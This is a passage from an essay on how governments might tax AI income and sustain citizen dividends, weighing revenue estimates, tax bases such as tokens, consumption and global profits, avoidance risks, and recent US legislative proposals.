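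Share ownership also has weaknesses. People short of money would sell their shares, and banning sales would make the shares more like a stipend. Shares in today's leading companies might also be worth little in twenty years. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Shares held by the state would not have the same effect, because the government would receive the profits without asking anyone. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* treats taxes and returns on public shareholdings as equivalent ways to claim AI income, which makes sense for judging whether a government can afford to pay everyone. In its model of the United States, a government that claimed about 15% of AI income could fund a transfer worth 11% of GDP once AI made automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive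 as before. If it claimed a third, 3.2 times would be enough. Going from a third to full nationalisation would lower the threshold much less, so a government that wants only to fund a dividend has little reason to own the companies outright.

### Ties other than taxes

All these arrangements depend on a government facing consequences if it breaks the rules. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a future, which he calls a tail risk, where production and military power no longer depend on population size. Elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income, and some incentive to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms. A constitutional dividend in such a country would be safe only if the courts upheld it and someone enforced their rulings.

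A government with automated police and offices could defy a court without having to persuade anyone to help. Kulveit and his co-authors add that AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they grew. Even if such a state collected 90% of its budget from citizens, it could still abolish the rules that made it depend on them.

Carvalho's main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions. More suppliers would weaken any one company's threat to withdraw its services, a withdrawal he compares to a national strike. They would also leave less profit to tax, as *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* warns. That may be good for accountability, since a government with less rent needs other taxpayers more. But competition cannot replace the dividend, because the lower prices it brings are of little use to people with no income.

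Kulveit and his co-authors suggest several institutional reforms, including faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can still understand, and AI delegates to argue for individuals' interests. They are not sure that giving citizens more direct control would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, which is the proposal most relevant to whether a dividend would last. A judge or treasury official can refuse an unlawful order to stop the payments, as long as the law reserves those jobs for people.

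## Could governments collect such a tax?

An AI tax would bring in very little money in 2026, and constitutional dividends and spending rules matter only if it brings in a lot.

### How much money is at stake

The US federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on work. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the research organisation RAND, puts labour's share of federal revenue at about two thirds. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put it at about three quarters. The estimates probably differ in how much of the individual income tax they attribute to labour, since that tax falls on pensions, investments and business income as well as wages. Korinek and Lockwood count retirement income as labour income, so they attribute about four fifths of the tax to labour. Payroll taxes supply 36% of revenue and the income tax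 49%, so their method gives 36 + 0.8 × 49, or 75%. RAND's figure implies that a little over three fifths of the income tax comes from labour, which might be because it leaves out pensions. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* gives 84%, which is too high because it counts all income and payroll taxes as taxes on labour.

An AI tax would raise very little compared with what the US government collects and borrows. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July. A 10% tax on all of it, including sales abroad, would raise about $10 billion. That is about 0.2% of federal receipts, which were $5,235 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Combined Statement of Receipts, Outlays, and Balances of the United States Government*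 (2025). Estate and gift taxes brought in $34 billion in just ten months of fiscal 2026, according to the US Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Burns's *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (2026) reports the deficit for fiscal 2026, which was about 200 times what the tax would raise.

Even on RAND's lower figure, a 10% tax would need about $35 trillion of AI revenue to replace the taxes on labour, which is 350 times the July figure and roughly the size of the US economy. The United States is very far from funding itself with such a tax, although the two companies are only part of the industry and their sales are growing fast.

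A government could instead come to rely on AI income through its ordinary taxes. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, describe projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. Official forecasts show US federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In every scenario the economists model, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the owners of capital, even though the United States taxes capital lightly.

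If these projections are right, the treasury may gain from the same change that takes away citizens' leverage, so the loss of wage taxes may not give governments a reason to slow automation. Wenger is less optimistic about revenue. He and his colleagues estimate that AI could displace 10% to 15% of American working hours over 15 years, with highly paid workers hit hardest. In their analysis, the loss of revenue depends on whether those workers find other work and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices. Monopoly prices presumably matter because the resulting profits are taxable, whereas customers' savings from lower prices are not.

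### What to tax

Tax officials can find sales of AI services in company accounts, but income from using AI in place of people is much harder to identify. If a law firm drafts contracts with AI and has a lawyer check them, nobody can say how much of the fee is due to the AI. Spencer Bastani, an economist quoted by Transformer, points out that it is hard even to tell whether a machine has replaced workers or made them more productive.

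The tax lawyer Xavier Oberson has suggested that a firm that replaces workers with AI should pay tax on an approximation of the salaries they would have earned. He bases this on the Swiss tax on the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. The tax might work for a firm that had just dismissed two junior lawyers, but a new firm that had never hired any would have no old salaries to tax and could undercut its rival. Once every firm uses AI, a tax on income earned with its help is the same as a tax on business income.

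Governments could restrict the tax to companies that sell AI, but a tax on gross revenue would apply even to those that lose money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. If a company has $100 in revenue and $120 in costs, a 10% revenue tax raises its loss from $20 to $30. A competitor with the same revenue but $90 in costs would owe its entire $10 profit. Sales between businesses add to the burden, because a company may pay suppliers who have raised their prices to cover the tax, then pay the tax again on its own revenue.

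Taxing profit avoids this, but companies that reinvest heavily may show little taxable profit for years. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, more than seven times what the 10% tax would raise. Withdrawing such breaks might raise much less, partly because companies that can't deduct equipment costs immediately can still deduct them in later years. The Tax Foundation, which opposes special taxes on AI, estimates that Senator Mark Warner's proposal to deny the immediate deduction would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

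Computing power and tokens are attractive tax bases because they are physical or countable, but neither measures value consistently. Irwin and colleagues describe a company that halves the calculations its model needs to produce the same website. A tax on calculations would fall by half, even though the website would be worth just as much. The number of tokens in a sentence also varies with the language and with how each model divides up text. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a think tank, makes a similar complaint about robot taxes: "What counts as one robot?"

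### Taxing consumption first and capital later

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood think the best tax base depends on how far automation has gone. In their first stage, human work matters less and less, but people are still the main consumers, so governments should mostly tax consumption. In the second, AI systems use much of what the economy produces, for example to build more data centres, so governments have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

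The move away from taxing wages follows from their formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, the one that Irwin and colleagues reproduce. A higher tax rate τ takes more of each wage, but people work less. With α again as capital's share of income and ε as the elasticity, revenue is proportional to

$$\tau\,(1-\tau)^{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

This is highest when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the limit.

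If the elasticity ε is 0.5, for example, and capital receives a third of income, roughly its share today, the wage tax rate that raises the most revenue is 75%, and it brings in 50% of output. When capital receives 90%, the best rate is 95%, but it brings in only 9.5%. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP. With this elasticity, no tax rate on wages could raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%. The formula holds the stock of capital fixed and gives revenue only as a share of output. If AI made the economy several times larger, wage taxes could shrink as a share and still grow in dollars.

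A consumption tax reaches more income because people who live on their wealth also pay it. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could raise all its present revenue with a 37.5% tax on consumption. They favour this tax because it doesn't discourage investment. It also helps accountability because households remain the taxpayers.

People would be less aware of paying a consumption tax, however. Shops usually hand over the tax, so households get no yearly bill and can't easily withhold payment in protest. If people live on a public stipend, the tax also has the same weakness as a taxed dividend, because the government is only collecting its own money back. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a progressive version, which would tax the difference between a person's income and net savings, as a way to tax the rich more heavily. It would probably also give people a bill to argue about.

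In the second stage, citizens are no longer the main source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital and a government that taxes it. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year. Under other plausible assumptions it is about 11%. People in the model live entirely on the tax revenue and consume all of it. The model assumes that whoever sets the rate wants what is best for the people. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt this assumption, though it is reasonable for finding the ideal rate.

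### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues designed their token tax for the first stage. AI companies with revenue above a threshold pay a percentage of what they bill final consumers for tokens. The country where the customer uses the AI collects the tax.

Businesses that buy AI are therefore exempt, which keeps the tax from building up at each step of production. But AI replaces workers when businesses use it, so a tax that exempts business use misses much of the income the proposal is meant to reach. It also can't remove an employer's incentive to choose AI over a person, which Irwin and colleagues give as a purpose of robot taxes in general.

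A company could under-report by counting the same text as fewer tokens, secretly substituting one model for another, or hiding the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the figures, but some AI companies own the cloud service and would be checking their own reports. The cloud company would first compare the reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. If this failed, the tax would be based on average use for that type of model and language, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, outside auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the first two methods reliable, so for now enforcement would require the third, which companies are likely to resist to protect their trade secrets.

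If the tax is a percentage of the bill, officials mainly need the bill, as they do for any sales tax, and may not need to count tokens. Token counts would matter for free chatbots funded by advertising and for AI bundled with other software.

A government that no longer needs its citizens may lose interest in supporting them, but it will still want money, and it will have more reason to tax AI once wages bring in less revenue. Irwin and colleagues confuse these two incentives when they use the rentier-state argument to call for passing the tax early. Instead, a guarantee that citizens will benefit has to come early, and Alaska's experience suggests that an ordinary law isn't enough.

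To address critics' fears for innovation, they suggest phasing in the tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels. This creates another difficulty. If legislators passed the law now, it would have no beneficiaries to defend it until the tax began years later, while the companies due to pay it would have a strong motive to get it repealed. A better argument for acting soon is that AI companies will probably have more money to fight a tax in ten years than they have now. Collecting a small tax early would also give officials some practice.

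### A global tax on profits

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes taxing all very profitable multinational companies more heavily, which avoids having to define AI. If OpenAI made $100 billion in profit, it might pay 30% or more while a small business paid 20%. The plan builds on two agreements, known as Pillar One and Pillar Two, that over 140 countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

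Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profit that a company makes from their residents, even if it has no office there. The countries where the customers are could tax a quarter of the company's profit above 10% of sales. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $30 billion on sales of $100 billion, a tenth of them in France. Its profit above 10% of sales is $20 billion. A quarter of that is $5 billion, and France could tax a tenth of this amount, or $500 million. At a 25% rate, France would collect $125 million. The Windfall Trust would raise the share that countries can tax from a quarter to as much as half.

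Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% for groups with yearly sales of at least €750 million. The Windfall Trust suggests gradually raising the rate, perhaps to 25%, and roughly guesses that this would bring in at least $400 billion more a year for governments worldwide. Smaller companies would still pay ordinary national rates, so the whole system would be progressive.

Pillar One has stalled over American objections, and Pillar Two is going ahead without applying to American multinationals. Since most of the leading AI companies are American, the plan would fail to reach most of the companies it is meant to tax. The Windfall Trust replies that it is planning for the long term, that American governments change, and that crises make unlikely policies possible. These points are true, but a tax on profits would still raise nothing from unprofitable AI companies, whatever the rate.

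If a country has no AI companies of its own, this money would come from foreigners and so resemble rent in Mahdavy's sense. Under Pillar One, however, the amount would still depend on what people and firms in the country buy.

### Avoidance and competition

Multinationals shift profits by moving ownership of software, patents and brands to an affiliate in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the group for using them. The Windfall Trust cites estimates that this costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. Taxing sales where the customer lives largely solves the problem, because consumers don't move abroad to avoid tax on a chatbot. Business customers are harder to locate, since a multinational can buy its AI through whichever subsidiary pays the least tax.

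Models that people run on their own machines are a more serious gap. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without buying tokens. A higher token tax makes this more attractive. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. That might catch a bank with its own data centre, but the register would not include ordinary laptops. The scheme would also give governments a new way to watch what people do with computers, even though the tax is meant to protect citizens' power.

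Experts disagree about how much countries need to coordinate. Bastani thinks capital would leave a country that taxed it much more heavily than others did. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor also quoted by Transformer, replies that high-tax countries already have most of the world's capital and economic activity, so they can act alone. His observation is correct, but it doesn't show that they can act alone, because they may have kept their capital by not raising taxes as far as an AI-funded state would need to.

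A tax on local sales gives companies less reason to leave, but their home government may retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the sales of its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Taxes are harder to pass, since EU tax laws generally need the consent of every member state, so one government that fears tariffs can block them.

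Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican co-chair of the Senate's AI caucus, makes the objection about innovation in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026): "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes can drive away innovative firms, and propose thresholds, exemptions for small companies and a gradual start. Korinek and Lockwood give a better answer, which is that a tax on final consumption leaves the incentive to invest mostly intact, and so does a tax on rent, if officials can separate rent from the normal return on investment. Gordon and Patel doubt that the present tax system can do this well.

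Gordon and Patel also point out that slowing AI conflicts with raising money, since a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI has less left to tax. But a tax that raises a lot of money helps governments do without taxes on wages, which could weaken their accountability to citizens. Supporters who want the state to keep needing its citizens might therefore prefer a tax that raises very little.

### What American legislators have proposed

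Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company running an open-weight model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Officials would therefore still have to decide when AI has replaced a worker.

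The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. A 3% tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs if each costs $60,000 a year. The rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that level. The increases would help people who lose their jobs, but the government would also collect more from AI companies just as it collected less from workers.

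Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax closer to the one suggested in "Gradual Disempowerment". *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes it as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, so companies could not subtract it from their profits before paying corporate tax. Among other senators, Ron Wyden wants to limit tax benefits for data centres and add an excise tax, and Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the energy data centres use. Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in them. Ramzanali's survey lists many more options, including water fees and a tax on robotaxis.

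The sponsors' stated reasons for the tax are jobs, inequality and making companies pay their fair share. They do not present it as a way to keep the government answerable to its citizens. The bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office comes closest. One of its findings is that a public fund would give Americans "a seat at the table", but this refers to decisions about how companies develop AI. Ramzanali lists checking concentrated economic and political power as one purpose of taxation, but he too is mainly concerned with companies.

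In an essay quoted by Roll Call, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for taxing AI by warning billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". This gives them a reason to support the tax only while the public can still force a government to act.
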